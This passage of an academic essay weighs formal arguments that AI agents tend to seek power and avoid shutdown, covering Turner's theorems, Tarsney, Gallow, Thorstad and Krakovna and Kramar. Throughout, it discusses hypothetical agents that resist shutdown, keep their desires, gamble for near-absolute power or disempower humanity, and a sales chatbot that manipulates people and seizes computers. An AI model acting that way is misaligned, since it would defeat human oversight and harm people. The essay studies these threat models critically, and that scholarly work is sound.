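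Three symmetric distributions give three different answers.

**Uniform.** If the four utilities are drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1, A wins with probability 1/2. Replacing each utility u by 1 − u leaves the distribution unchanged but swaps the top gap and the bottom gap, so each is equally likely to be the larger.

**Exponential.** A light bulb's lifetime follows an exponential distribution if its chance of failing in the next hour doesn't depend on its age. Let the four utilities be the lifetimes of four such bulbs. The gap between the two worst outcomes is the wait from the first failure to the second. Three bulbs are still working during that wait, so it is on average a third as long as it would be with one bulb. The gap between the two best outcomes is the wait from the third failure to the fourth, when only one bulb is left. The first gap is longer than the second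 with probability 1/(1 + 3), so A wins with probability 1/4.

**Mirror-image exponential.** If we reverse the sign of every utility, the gaps swap places, and A wins with probability 3/4. Most outcomes are now close to the best one, and a few are much worse.

Exponential lifetimes have no upper limit, but Tarsney confines utilities to between 0 and 1. We can fix this by dividing all four utilities in each draw by one more than the largest of them. For example, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 3 become 0.05, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.75. Dividing all of an agent's utilities by the same positive number doesn't change its choices, so option A still wins with probability 1/4. The rescaled distribution is symmetric and has a positive density throughout the cube of utility functions, so it meets all three conditions. Subtracting each rescaled utility from 1 gives the mirror-image case.

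These three distributions assign probability zero to the same sets, so the choice among them can affect whether a claim holds for a majority of utility functions, but not whether it holds for almost all of them. We can also make the probability of choosing A as close to 0 or 1 as we like by concentrating a symmetric distribution near the orbit of 1, 0, 0, 0 or that of 0, 1, 1, 1.

A numerical measure of power can't resolve this. Tarsney considers measuring power as the highest probability the agent can give a set of outcomes, averaged over all possible sets. With four outcomes there are 16 sets, and options A and B both score 31/48. But depending on the distribution over goals, a random agent may be almost certain to choose A or almost certain to choose B. Any complete ranking, whether it puts A first, puts B first or ranks them equally, therefore makes a wrong prediction under some permitted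 distribution.

### Gallow's sampling assumptions

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also models goals as random but makes different assumptions. An agent has a desire for each possible world, which is a complete way that things might turn out, and we measure that desire with a number. He assumes that

1. our expectation of the number is the same for every world,
2. the distribution for each world has mirror symmetry, so that the number is as likely to exceed this mean by any given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount, and
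3. the numbers for different worlds are independent.

Gallow also assumes that each number has a continuous distribution. His assumptions don't imply Tarsney's, or vice versa. Gallow's model allows the spread of the numbers to differ from world to world, and Tarsney's allows utilities to be dependent or skewed.

If the agent cares only about which of the four outcomes occurs and the distribution over utilities is mirror-symmetric, options A and B each win with probability 1/2, because reflecting all four utilities about their mean swaps the top gap and the bottom gap. Mirror symmetry excludes the exponential distribution and its mirror image.

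For the same reason, Gallow can prove that in a one-off choice, a random agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. The difference between the acts' expected utilities is a weighted sum of the outcomes' utilities, which are independent. If each utility is distributed symmetrically about the same mean, the difference is as likely to be positive as negative. Without symmetry, the result can fail. If the utilities are drawn independently from the same exponential distribution, there is only a 4/9 probability that a lottery with chances 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of three outcomes has higher expected utility than one with chances 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3 of the same outcomes.

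Some acts can be more likely than others to be best overall, even if each act in any pair is equally likely to be the better one. Gallow calls a means convergent if the agent's chance of choosing it from n options is greater than 1/n, and he finds three biases of this kind.

Suppose that every world's utility comes from the same normal distribution, and that different acts always lead to different worlds. The expected utility of an act that leads to one world for certain then varies as widely as the utility of a single world. If an act makes four worlds equally likely, high and low utilities partly cancel out, and the spread of its expected utility is half as wide. An act that leaves less to chance therefore has a wider spread, which makes it more likely to be the best or the worst of several. For example, if one act has a certain result and two others each spread their probability evenly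 over four worlds, the first has about a 40 per cent chance of being best and each of the others about 30 per cent.

Suppose the agent can either keep its desires and then choose between prizes a and b, or change its desires so that it will choose a. It might also care whether its desires change, so there are three possible worlds: it keeps its desires and gets a, keeps them and gets b, or changes them and gets a. Gallow shows that the agent is more than 50 per cent likely to keep its desires. If the values it assigns to the three worlds have the same distribution, the probability is 2/3, because changing is best only if that world has the highest of the three values.

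Suppose an agent can take the one prize available today or wait and choose from four tomorrow. If the prizes' values have the same distribution, today's is the best with probability 1/5, so the agent waits with probability 4/5. This bias towards having more choices later exists both for agents that choose a complete plan at the start and stick to it, and for agents that plan around what they predict they will want at each later stage. Gallow notes that its size may differ in more complicated cases.

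If different acts lead to different worlds, an agent chooses any given act out of n with a probability of at least 1/2^(n−1), which is 1/4 for three acts and 1/8 for four. The probability is lowest for an act that leaves so much to chance that its expected utility hardly varies from the mean. Such an act is best only if all the others have expected utilities below the mean.

### Why these biases need not favour power

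Gallow denies that any of the three biases amounts to a bias towards power in the ordinary sense. Acquiring resources or better technology doesn't generally leave less to chance. Cognitive enhancement might leave more to chance, since an agent may not be able to predict what it will do once it is more intelligent.

Having more choices later is also different from staying alive. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again, for up to four rounds. There are five plans: take the safe option in round 1, 2, 3 or 4, or play every round. If all five plans are equally likely, the agent plays in the first round with probability 4/5. The bias is towards acts that might lead to more choices, and such acts can be dangerous.

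It also doesn't follow that the agent would try to remove humans. Humans might threaten its future options, but other agents also give it choices to make, and a world without them might offer fewer. An attempt to remove them could also have unpredictable results, which would count against it under the first bias. And an act can be more likely than the alternatives but still unlikely. Gallow compares this to people picking a number between one and a billion, who are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034 but very unlikely to pick either.

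A commenter on an earlier draft of Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* argued that in a realistic environment most random agents would start by gaining resources or improving their technology, because the extra control would be useful later. Gallow replied that two biases compete in such cases. More plans begin with a power-seeking step, but those plans tend to leave more to chance, and he didn't know which effect would be stronger. He was confident only that an agent that sticks to a complete plan is as likely to prefer any one plan to any other as the reverse. The commenter answered that one can infer little about first moves from these even odds. In the example with five prizes, each plan has an even chance of beating any other, but four of the five plans begin with waiting. Similarly, nearly all the best plans might begin with improving technology, even if no single plan that does so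 has better than even odds against any given alternative.

Other commenters questioned the independence assumption, arguing that an agent will probably value similar worlds similarly. This greatly affects conclusions about power. Suppose one move leads to a choice between two nearly identical worlds, and another leads to a choice between two very different ones. If all four worlds have independent values with the same distribution, each move is best with probability 1/2. But if the two similar worlds have practically the same value and the values are otherwise independent, the first move in effect gives the agent one draw from the distribution, while the second gives it the better of two. The second move is then best with probability about 2/3, so an agent would tend to favour moves that let it change the world more.

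A distribution like this also violates Tarsney's symmetry condition, because swapping one of the similar worlds with one of the different ones changes which worlds have nearly equal values. Symmetry therefore assumes that we know neither which outcomes the agent prefers nor which ones resemble one another. We usually know something about resemblance, and taking it into account may make power-seeking more likely.

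### Near-absolute power

Tarsney argues that the differences between agents matter less when absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is available. An agent with absolute power can choose its favourite outcome, so no alternative has a higher expected utility, whether the agent is easy or hard to please. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, because small changes in the available lotteries make only small differences to expected utility.

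Suppose option C lets an agent give any of the four outcomes a probability of 97 per cent, with 1 per cent for each of the others. All of option B's lotteries lie in the interior of option C's set, so every agent that isn't indifferent among all four outcomes prefers C to B. But option A lets an agent rule out an outcome completely and option C doesn't, so an agent with utilities 0, 1, 1 and 1 gets 1 from option A and only 0.99 from option C.

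Gaining power also usually requires giving something up. Gallow points out that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends without incurring costs, its usefulness is as trivial as that of cost-free birthday candles. He doesn't try to become a billionaire, although the money would help him, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. Tarsney answers that results like his own are not trivial, because an agent that strictly prefers a more powerful position will accept some risk to reach it.

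How much risk an agent will accept depends on its goals. Suppose it can choose option A, option B or a gamble that gives it absolute power if it succeeds and its worst outcome if it fails. With utilities 0, 1, 1 and 1, the agent already gets 1 from option A, so it won't accept any risk of failure. With utilities 1, 0, 0 and 0, the best it can get without the gamble is 1/2, so it accepts any risk below 50 per cent.

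The table compares the same three distributions as before.

| Distribution of utilities | Prefers option A to option B | Accepts a 10% risk of failure | Accepts a one-in-three risk of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 96% | 50% |
| Exponential | 25% | 99% | 75% |
| Mirror-image exponential | 75% | 84% | 25% |

When the risk is 10 per cent, a large majority of agents gamble under all three distributions, which supports Tarsney's argument. When it is one in three, the distributions disagree as much as they did about options A and B, because the agents that accept the gamble are the ones that prefer B to A. If the utilities are rescaled so that the worst is 0 and the best is 1, and s is the sum of the other two, then option A is worth (1 + s)/3, option B (3 + s)/6, and the gamble 2/3. The gamble beats each option exactly when s is below 1, which is also when B beats A.

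Tarsney acknowledges this kind of limit. He expects absolute or near-absolute power to tempt most expected-utility maximizers, unless their prospects without it are already very good or seeking it has very large downsides. His results are therefore more informative about an agent that could plausibly achieve such power than about one in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people come nowhere near it and pursuing power is risky.

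An agent might also have an intrinsic dislike of seeking power. If that dislike can be arbitrarily strong, no goal is absolutely convergent, because some agents will refuse even a large gain in power. Tarsney suggests that the weak and strict grades of convergence might still hold, since someone who doesn't know an agent's basic preferences has no reason to think an aversion to power-seeking more likely than an attraction to it. He leaves a full treatment to future work.

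One agent's power also need not reduce anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that they would accept any toppings another proposed, so each has absolute power over the order. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't give way, but his theorems don't cover the disempowerment of others.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that power would help agents achieve many different goals. The second is that many agents are likely to pursue it, and the third is that they are likely to pursue it so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Each claim is stronger than the one before. Thorstad has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values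 other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Similarly, an agent could want more power and still refuse to harm humanity to get it. Thorstad takes Gallow's results as evidence that nobody can establish the third claim without substantive assumptions about what the agent is like and what it wants.

Tarsney doesn't defend the third claim, but he notes that a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about. He thinks it would be more useful to calculate how likely such an agent would be to seek power when its chance of success is small and failure would leave it much worse off. That calculation requires a well-motivated distribution over the agent's utility functions, which symmetry alone can't provide.

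## How the list of outcomes and the choice of environment change the verdict

A distribution over goals is symmetric only relative to a list of outcomes. The symmetry makes every outcome on the list equally likely to have the highest reward, so listing more ways to shut down makes shutdown more likely to be best, even if nothing else about the agent's situation changes.

### Splitting one state into nine

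Suppose only the final state matters for the earlier agent with four terminal states (off, A, B and C). If the four rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, shutdown is best with probability 1/4. Now suppose the agent can leave any of nine messages on its screen as it switches off, and we list these as nine terminal states, each with its own reward drawn the same way. Nine of the 12 terminal states are now shutdown states, so shutdown is best with probability 9/12.

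The orbit-majority verdict also reverses. The nine shutdown states contain three separate copies of the set {A, B, C}, so by Turner and Tadepalli's n-to-1 theorem, at least three times as many members of every orbit strictly favour shutdown as strictly favour carrying on.

If all nine states must share one reward, the probability goes back to 1/4. If the messages come in three colours and only the colour affects the reward, the probability is 3/6. If the message is random, shutdown is worth the average of nine rewards, which is rarely higher than the largest of the three other rewards.

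| How we list shutdown | Chance that shutdown is best |
|---|---|
| One state | 25% |
| Nine states, separate rewards, agent picks | 75% |
| Nine states, three different rewards, agent picks | 50% |
| Nine states, one shared reward | 25% |
| Nine states, separate uniform rewards, chance picks | 14% |

In every row, neither choice is typical in the residual or the prevalent sense, so here the list affects only claims about shares.

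The principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities we have no reason to tell apart, has the same weakness. In 1889 the mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. The answer is 1/3 if we pick the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick its distance from the centre, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint. *Typical Worlds* (2019) discusses Bas van Fraassen's version, a factory that makes cubes of unknown size. If the sides range from 0 to 1, the probability that a cube's side is below 1/2 is 1/2 if we treat equal ranges of side length as equally likely, but 1/8 if we treat equal ranges of volume that way. Which choice seems natural often depends on whether we are interested in sides or volumes.

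### Does the agent's design settle the list?

Turner once accepted that his results depended on subjective choices of this kind, but he rejected the objection in *MDPs are not subjective*. Engineers who train an agent decide what it receives as input, such as camera images or Pac-Man screens, and which outputs count as actions. Turner argues that these choices and the rules of the environment together determine the list of states. He therefore considers it a factual error about the agent's input to count death by the red ghost in Pac-Man as "5 googolplex" terminal states (a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). He grants that if there really were that many, and reward functions could tell them all apart, optimal policies would tend to make the agent die at once.

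This rules out splitting states at will, but somebody still has to choose the encoding, as Adam Shimi pointed out in the comments on the forum version of *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*. One could describe Pac-Man with only three states: the start, death by the red ghost, and survival. Avoiding the ghost would then lead to no more options than dying. Shimi thought that practical needs exclude the extremes, because an agent with too few states plays badly and one with too many is unwieldy. He expected the acceptable encodings in between to give similar results. Turner agreed that there is no single correct encoding. He proposed considering each encoding that engineers might use, along with the reward functions they might assign under it, and applying the theorems to each. He found it plausible that the choice would make little practical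 difference, but did not claim to have shown it.

Small details of how an environment is encoded can change what a result means. In Turner and colleagues' version of Pac-Man, the "game over" state shows the final configuration of the game, so an agent that dies later ends in a different terminal state. Some of the thousands of alternatives to immediate death may therefore be other deaths. The theorem implies that most reward functions create an incentive to avoid this particular death, which is weaker than an incentive to avoid death in general.

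An encoding also gives no reason to treat all the states as equally likely to be the best one. It determines only which differences a reward function could respond to. Nobody would expect a designer to choose rewards independently for two Pac-Man screens that differ by a single dot. *Against Self-Location* (2024) argues similarly that a rule for assigning probabilities to where one is in the world gains no advantage from coming with its own partition, unless there is reason to think that partition uniquely compelling.

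### The Dreamland problem

Thorstad uses state splitting to argue against the theorems. He starts with an environment in which the agent can enter one of two small rooms or a shutdown state, with no way back. He then replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that each correspond to a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between any two Dreamland states in one step but can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the options in each room, so entering Dreamland wins or draws against entering either room in every orbit. For example, if the agent can settle in any of 97 Dreamland states or three states elsewhere, and rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, Dreamland is best with probability 97 per cent.

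Defenders of the theorems can accept this conclusion. But then engineers could make such agents harmless by teaching them about Dreamland, and Thorstad argues that a threat with such an easy fix is not durable. Or defenders can reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to this reply, but he thinks it abandons the counting argument. If a large network and a single shutdown state would have about the same effect on the agent's behaviour, we can't infer much from the fact that shutdown is a single state.

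The first answer is hard to believe, because an agent that gets its reward from making steel gets nothing from any Dreamland state, however many there are. An agent would be tempted by Dreamland only if its rewards varied from one way of counting sheep to another.

The second answer is better, and a defender can add a rule to it that two states count as different only if a plausible goal could give them different rewards. Under this rule, Dreamland counts as one outcome, while a world full of steel and a world full of forests still count as two. In the example with 97 Dreamland states, the probability falls from 97 per cent to 25 per cent.

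But the rule applies to the other outcomes too. Only a handful of the thousands of final Pac-Man screens may differ in ways that matter to any plausible goal, so a ratio of a million to one may also shrink. Shutdown can also be more than one outcome, because the world goes on after a machine switches off. If the goal is about steel, shutting down before the steel is finished is different from shutting down afterwards. An agent that can influence what it leaves behind therefore has several shutdown outcomes to choose from.

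The word "plausible" causes a deeper problem, because any difference could matter under some conceivable goal. The rule therefore needs a judgement about which goals are likely. That judgement already determines the probability of shutdown, so counting outcomes adds nothing. The remaining argument is closer to Bostrom's original argument for self-preservation, which doesn't depend on how the outcomes are listed, but also doesn't give a proportion of goals.

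### Rewards built from features

Turner himself came to regard free permutation as unrealistic. The theorems assume that if designers might specify one reward function, they might also specify its permutations. But designers reward features they can observe, such as points for eating dots or for scoring a touchdown. They are unlikely to write most permutations of such a reward function, because those would assign high and low rewards to states with no simple rule behind them.

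He therefore studied permutations of the features' weights. In a simplified version of one of his examples, going left leads to two final squares, both marked with triangles, and going right leads to three, marked with circles or stars. If each square has its own independent reward, going right is best with probability 3/5. If the reward depends only on the shape, there are three rewards, one for each shape. Two of the shapes are on the right, so the probability rises to 2/3.

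Basing reward on features can also weaken the tendency. Turner notes that if reward depended only on whether the agent is alive or dead, survival and death would be equally favoured, even where separate rewards for every state would favour survival by 1,000 to 1.

Sometimes no permutation of the reward weights changes which direction the agent prefers. Suppose the reward is ax + by, where x and y are the agent's coordinates. Going left leads to (−1, 0) and then (−1, −1), and going right leads to (1, 0) and then (1, 1). If a and b are −1 and −2, the best final reward is 3 on the left and −1 on the right. Swapping the weights leaves both negative, so the agent still goes left, and every member of the orbit favours left. If the weights are 1 and 2 instead, every member of their orbit favours right.

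For the general case, Turner relies on the condition that retargetable rules must meet, which is that designers might actually choose the permuted objectives. This condition is far easier to meet in some cases than in others. For example, the reward in the strategy game *StarCraft II* might be a weighted sum of the resources the agent holds at the end. Turner expects an agent to gather resources if at least one weight is positive. If all the weights are negative, he expects it to throw its resources away and then be indifferent to losing. A designer who wants a competent player would choose positive weights, so power-seeking is likely here, but the argument depends on what the features measure and which weights people choose.

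### Utility functions over histories

We can also make finer distinctions, rather than merging states, and let a goal depend on everything that happens. Suppose an agent issues ten commands, each 0 or 1. If the first command is 0, the agent shuts itself down, its screen goes blank for good, and its later commands have no effect. If the first is 1, the screen shows each of the nine later commands in turn. The table assumes that the utilities of distinct outcomes are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution.

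| What utility depends on | Outcomes with shutdown | Outcomes without | Chance that shutdown is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final screen | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| The whole sequence of screens | 1 | 512 | 1/513 |
| The sequence of screens and commands | 512 | 512 | 1/2 |

The environment is the same in all three rows. For an agent that flips pixels in a camera image, Turner found a moderate tendency to survive with rewards on states, an extremely strong one with utilities over sequences of observations, and none with utilities over actions and observations together. In the last case, he expects optimal behaviour to look like random twitching.

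Any behaviour can be optimal when utility depends on commands. We can give any chosen sequence of commands a utility of 1 and every other sequence 0, so no sequence is suboptimal for almost every utility function, in either the residual or the prevalent sense. If we attach rewards to states instead, the agent that walks back and forth between two rooms is suboptimal for almost every reward function, so a finer list of outcomes can overturn even an "almost every" claim.

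A commenter called Ofer used this effect to question the theorems. He imagined a student who records every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the blog's contents, every sequence of actions leads to a different state, and all states have equal POWER when rewards are independent and identically distributed. Adding the blog would therefore remove the tendency to seek power, even though the blog is irrelevant.

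Turner answered that ordinary records, such as security camera footage, stop capturing an agent's choices once the agent is dead, so death still closes off possibilities. The tendency disappears only if the log keeps recording commands after they stop having any effect, as in the third row of the table. Ofer replied that the environment needs no separate log if one can work out all past actions from its present state. This is possible in any deterministic, reversible world, as long as different actions have different effects.

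Ofer and Turner also disagreed about a sales chatbot in the comments on *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*. In Ofer's example, the state preserves every message, including those the chatbot sends after the customer has left. He argued that a chatbot rewarded for the customer's payments might do best by manipulating people and taking control of computers. Turner accepted that a particular reward function might have a complicated optimum, but he denied that most reward functions would favour such messages, because every message leads to an equally large tree of later states. Ofer clarified that he meant one particular reward function. He would rely on claims about "most reward functions" only if an AI's reward were drawn uniformly from all of them, and he thought reward functions with shorter descriptions deserved more weight.

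### Weighting goals by simplicity

A standard way to favour short descriptions is to give each computable reward function a probability of roughly 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. There are countably many programs, so this measure gives probability one to a countable set. Countable sets of reward functions are meagre and shy, so a theorem about almost every reward function, in either sense, implies nothing about one drawn this way.

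Turner tried to show that power-seeking keeps some probability under such a measure. If a program computes a reward function that favours the smaller set of options, adding instructions that permute the states gives a program for a reward function that favours the larger set. If those instructions take K bits, the reward functions that favour the larger set have at least about 2⁻ᴷ times the total probability of those that favour the smaller set.

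This guarantee is very weak. For K = 20, the factor is about one in a million, so shutdown could still be almost certain. Ofer pointed out that the extra instructions would have to describe the environment and test for suitable permutations, which would take far more than 100 bits. Even 100 bits would give a factor of about 10⁻³⁰. Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors, had suggested that power-seeking would be at worst slightly less probable than the alternative, but withdrew the claim after this exchange. Turner regards the true probability as much higher than the bound, since many permutations would work and many power-seeking reward functions have short programs of their own. That seems likely in many environments, but it is a conjecture.

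It is equally unclear whether simplicity restores the tendency for utilities over actions. Ofer thought it would, because a goal that depends on a long series of actions takes many bits to describe. Turner replied that some goals about actions have very short descriptions, such as a utility of 1 for taking a given action at a given step, and that these descriptions are about equally short for every action.

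The ten-command example supports both of them. "Show as many 1s as possible" requires the agent to stay on, while "issue as many 0s as possible" makes it shut down at once. Neither goal is obviously simpler. The first might be ten bits shorter, and so about 1,000 times as probable, in a programming language with a built-in term for the screen, but a language built around commands could reverse the ratio. Choosing a language has the same kind of effect as choosing a list of outcomes.

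### Which environments have the symmetries?

The theorems also depend on the environment. Tarsney lists their "substantial assumptions about the decision situations the agent faces" as one of the theorems' limitations. Turner and colleagues argue that structured environments often meet these assumptions. For instance, if a robot can move among three similar rooms, its long-run options divide into three matching sets. Turner has written that most environments people think about seem to have suitable symmetries, but that randomly generated ones are unlikely to have them.

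Commenters on his posts looked for exceptions. One described a one-way street of five states, where the agent can stay put or move on to the next state, and the last state represents shutdown. Suppose the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent maximizes its average reward. The first state has a POWER of 5/6, and the second has 4/5 because the agent can reach one fewer state from it. Yet the agent moves on from the first state with probability 4/5, since it stays only if that state has the highest reward of the five. Under most reward functions, then, the best move from the first state reduces POWER, as in Turner and colleagues' own counterexample. The same is true at the second and third states.

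Turner replied that the theorem doesn't cover this choice. It compares two actions that lead to separate sets of long-run options, and here an agent that stays can still go everywhere it could have gone by moving. He added that the agent still tends not to end up in the last state, which is best with probability only 1/5. He agreed that the paper should explain its conditions more clearly.

Another dispute concerned a robot in a room with a vase. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately, because breaking it removes options. A commenter objected that swapping "broken" and "intact" turns every reward function that favours preserving the vase into one that favours breaking it. Turner answered that the claim was only about breaking it at once. The two positions are compatible. If each final position of the robot is possible with the vase intact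 or broken, and all the rewards are independent, a robot that maximizes average reward does best with the vase broken half the time, but it never has to break the vase immediately.

Randomness is a more serious problem. Suppose one of the ghosts in Pac-Man moves at random. Running into a ghost then guarantees one final screen, but an agent that survives can't guarantee any particular one. Permuting states can't turn a guaranteed outcome into several possible ones, so the required copy doesn't exist. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make their condition hard to satisfy, and they leave "almost similar" sets of options to future work.

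Adding a little randomness to the example with four terminal states can change the verdict. Suppose an agent that carries on can aim for A, B or C, but reaches its target only 90 per cent of the time and each of the other two 5 per cent of the time. Shutdown always works. Let the rewards be 1, 1, 1 and 0. If off gets the 0, carrying on is better. In the other three members of the orbit, off gets a 1 and carrying on is worth at most 0.95, so shutdown is strictly better. Without the randomness, these three would be ties. Any amount of this randomness, however small, gives shutdown a three-to-one majority in this orbit.

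With independent uniform rewards, though, shutdown is best only about 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent without the randomness. So the tendency to carry on can persist when the theorem's condition fails, but it no longer holds in every orbit.

The claim that "most environments" encourage power-seeking requires a measure over environments too, and neither Turner and colleagues nor their commenters defend one. When a commenter asked for evidence, Turner pointed to Pac-Man, tic-tac-toe, the room with the vase and a grid game called SafeLife. These examples show that the theory is useful in some familiar settings, but researchers picked them, so they can't establish what proportion of environments encourage power-seeking.

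The obvious measures on environments give strange results. With fixed numbers of states and actions, an environment is a table of transition probabilities, or a point in a finite-dimensional space. Almost all such tables, in both the residual and the measure sense, contain only positive probabilities. The agent can get from any state to any other, no state is terminal, and its first move has no effect on the best long-run average reward it can achieve. Permanent shutdown requires a state that the agent stays in with probability exactly 1, so almost no environment allows it.

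If we count deterministic environments with 100 states and two actions, treating every destination as equally likely, a given state is terminal with probability only 1 in 10,000, because both actions must lead back to it. Machines with off switches are nonetheless common because people build them that way, so a realistic measure would have to describe the environments in which people deploy agents.

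## From most possible goals to the goals that training produces

People don't pick environments at random, and training doesn't pick goals at random either. To predict what a real agent will do from the theorems about reward functions, we need two premises:

1. Most reward functions favour carrying on over shutting down.
2. The goal that training gives an agent resembles a random draw from those reward functions, so that a goal and its permutations are about equally likely.

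If the agent pursues its goal competently, it follows that it will probably carry on.

The theorems support the first premise in environments with the right symmetries. The second premise is a claim about training, and no theorem about reward functions can establish it. Tarsney's random agents satisfy the second premise by assumption, and Tarsney separates whether power is useful for most goals from how much this lets us predict about future AI systems.

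A formula shows how much depends on the second premise. Suppose that N endings other than shutdown are equally likely to be a trained agent's favourite, and that shutdown is w times as likely as any one of them. Then shutdown is the favourite with probability w/(w + N). With three other endings, this probability is 25 per cent if w = 1 and 90 per cent if w = 27. With 999 other endings, it is less than 3 per cent if w = 27, and w would have to be about 9,000 for it to reach 90 per cent. So counting endings is informative if w stays roughly constant as the list grows, but not if w grows in proportion to the list.

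### Values an agent could easily have had

Thorstad argues that we learn little about an agent's behaviour by permuting its values, because the agent acts on the values it has. The permuted values would matter if the agent could easily have had them instead, for example after slightly different training, but he denies that this is generally true.

Thorstad's example is a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers describes someone who likes robbery, but he doesn't think he could easily have become that person. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 gives four values with 24 permutations, and a crime has the highest value in 18 of them. This is the same ratio as for the agent with four terminal states, yet nobody would infer a 75 per cent chance that Thorstad commits a crime. Listing more crimes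 wouldn't raise the chance much, just as adding states to Dreamland shouldn't make it much more attractive. In the formula, w grows with the list of crimes, because whatever taught him not to rob people also taught him not to blackmail them.

Turner and colleagues argue that good reward functions may be hard to find, even for well-meaning designers, and this answers part of the objection. But Thorstad thinks that a superintelligent agent could learn to prefer shutdown to disempowering humanity even from quite imperfect training. His example is convincing because we know a lot about how people acquire their values. Nobody knows as much about how superintelligent agents would acquire theirs, so the example shows that the second premise can fail badly, but not that training will succeed.

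The known failures of training don't look like random permutations either. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. It had learned a goal that was wrong but closely related to the right one. If its rewards had been a random permutation of the correct rewards, it might just as well have gone after walls or floor tiles.

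### Drawing from the goals that fit the training

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) replaces the set of all reward functions with the set that training has not ruled out.

1. Divide the states into those that the agent visited during training and those that it did not.
2. Call a reward function training-compatible if the agent's behaviour in the visited states is optimal for it.
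3. Assume that the agent learns a goal equivalent to a reward function, and that training picks this function uniformly at random from the compatible ones.
4. Put the agent in a new state from which it can reach only unvisited states. One action leads to shutdown and the others lead elsewhere.
5. Permute the rewards of the unvisited states. The new reward function is still compatible, so Turner and Tadepalli's n-to-1 theorem applies.

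They illustrate compatibility with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end of the level are both compatible with what the agent did. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

The fifth step works if the agent could not have reached the new states in training. Otherwise, a high reward in one of them might have made a different action optimal during training, and the permuted reward function would not be compatible.

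The theorem also requires states that can replace shutdown as the agent's best option. A state is recurrent if some policy is certain to keep returning to it. V is the discounted count of visits to such a state, with a visit on the first step counting as 1. If the agent needs three steps to reach a room where it can stay, V = γ² + γ³ + … = γ²/(1 − γ), which exceeds 1 when γ is above about 0.62.

Krakovna and Kramar assume that rewards are never negative and that shutdown pays its reward only once. If shutdown is optimal, then r(off) ≥ V r(room), so off has a higher reward than the room. If we swap the two rewards, going to the room and staying there earns V r(off), while shutting down earns r(room), so the agent avoids shutdown. If n recurrent states have V above 1, there are n such swaps, and the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals. This is 75 per cent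 for three rooms and 99 per cent for 99 rooms.

The proof works if permuting the rewards of unvisited states leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if the rewards are not drawn uniformly. This helps when rewards have no upper limit, because no uniform distribution exists in that case.

Giving the shutdown reward only once matters too. In Turner and colleagues' setting, an agent that is off receives the reward for being off at every step. Suppose an agent can either shut down or immediately enter a single room and stay there, and that the two rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If the agent receives the shutdown reward at every step, shutdown is best half the time. If it receives that reward only once and γ = 0.9, shutdown is best only when r(off) is more than ten times r(room), which has a probability of 5 per cent.

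Krakovna and Kramar present the random draw as a simplifying assumption and ask for research into how likely it is to hold. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that it is implausible. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes might come across an unattended albino snake for the first time. If the assumption held for them, they would be as likely to steal the snake as to walk away, and every further option, such as using the snake to scare children, would make walking away less likely. But people learn general features of situations, such as whether an act is theft. Thorstad cites evidence that current AI systems do too, so a system that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one.

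CoinRun supports Thorstad on this point. If training had left the rewards of unvisited states to chance, an agent in an unfamiliar level would have headed for an arbitrary spot. The real agent ran to the end of the level, as it had in training. But it had learned the wrong feature, and the same could happen with shutdown. An agent that had learned to keep collecting points would have a reason to avoid shutdown, whatever a count of reward functions showed. Thorstad accepts that training may include too little experience of shutdown requests or catastrophic risks. He objects that Krakovna and Kramar's theorem gives no evidence of this, because it assumes that training has no influence on behaviour in new states.

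### Reward as a training signal

Krakovna and Kramar allow the learned goal to differ from the training reward. They cite Turner (2022), who argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that deep reinforcement learning agents won't come to value their reward signal intrinsically and primarily. He also warns that we should not usually think of reward as a utility function, which ranks outcomes by how good they are.

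In deep reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts a neural network's parameters so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. If engineers reward a robot for picking up rubbish, the algorithm strengthens the computations that made the robot recognize rubbish and go towards it. The trained network need not represent reward or tend to pursue it.

This weakens the link between theorems about optimal policies and trained systems. Those theorems describe the policies that maximize a given reward function, so they apply to a network only if it behaves as though it were maximizing one. Even then, that function may not be the one the engineers wrote.

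The warning applies less to retargetability, which doesn't require an optimal agent. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that retargetable training procedures may eventually produce agents that seek power over humans. But someone would have to show that changing the rewards redirects a particular procedure in the required way.

### Counting functions and counting networks

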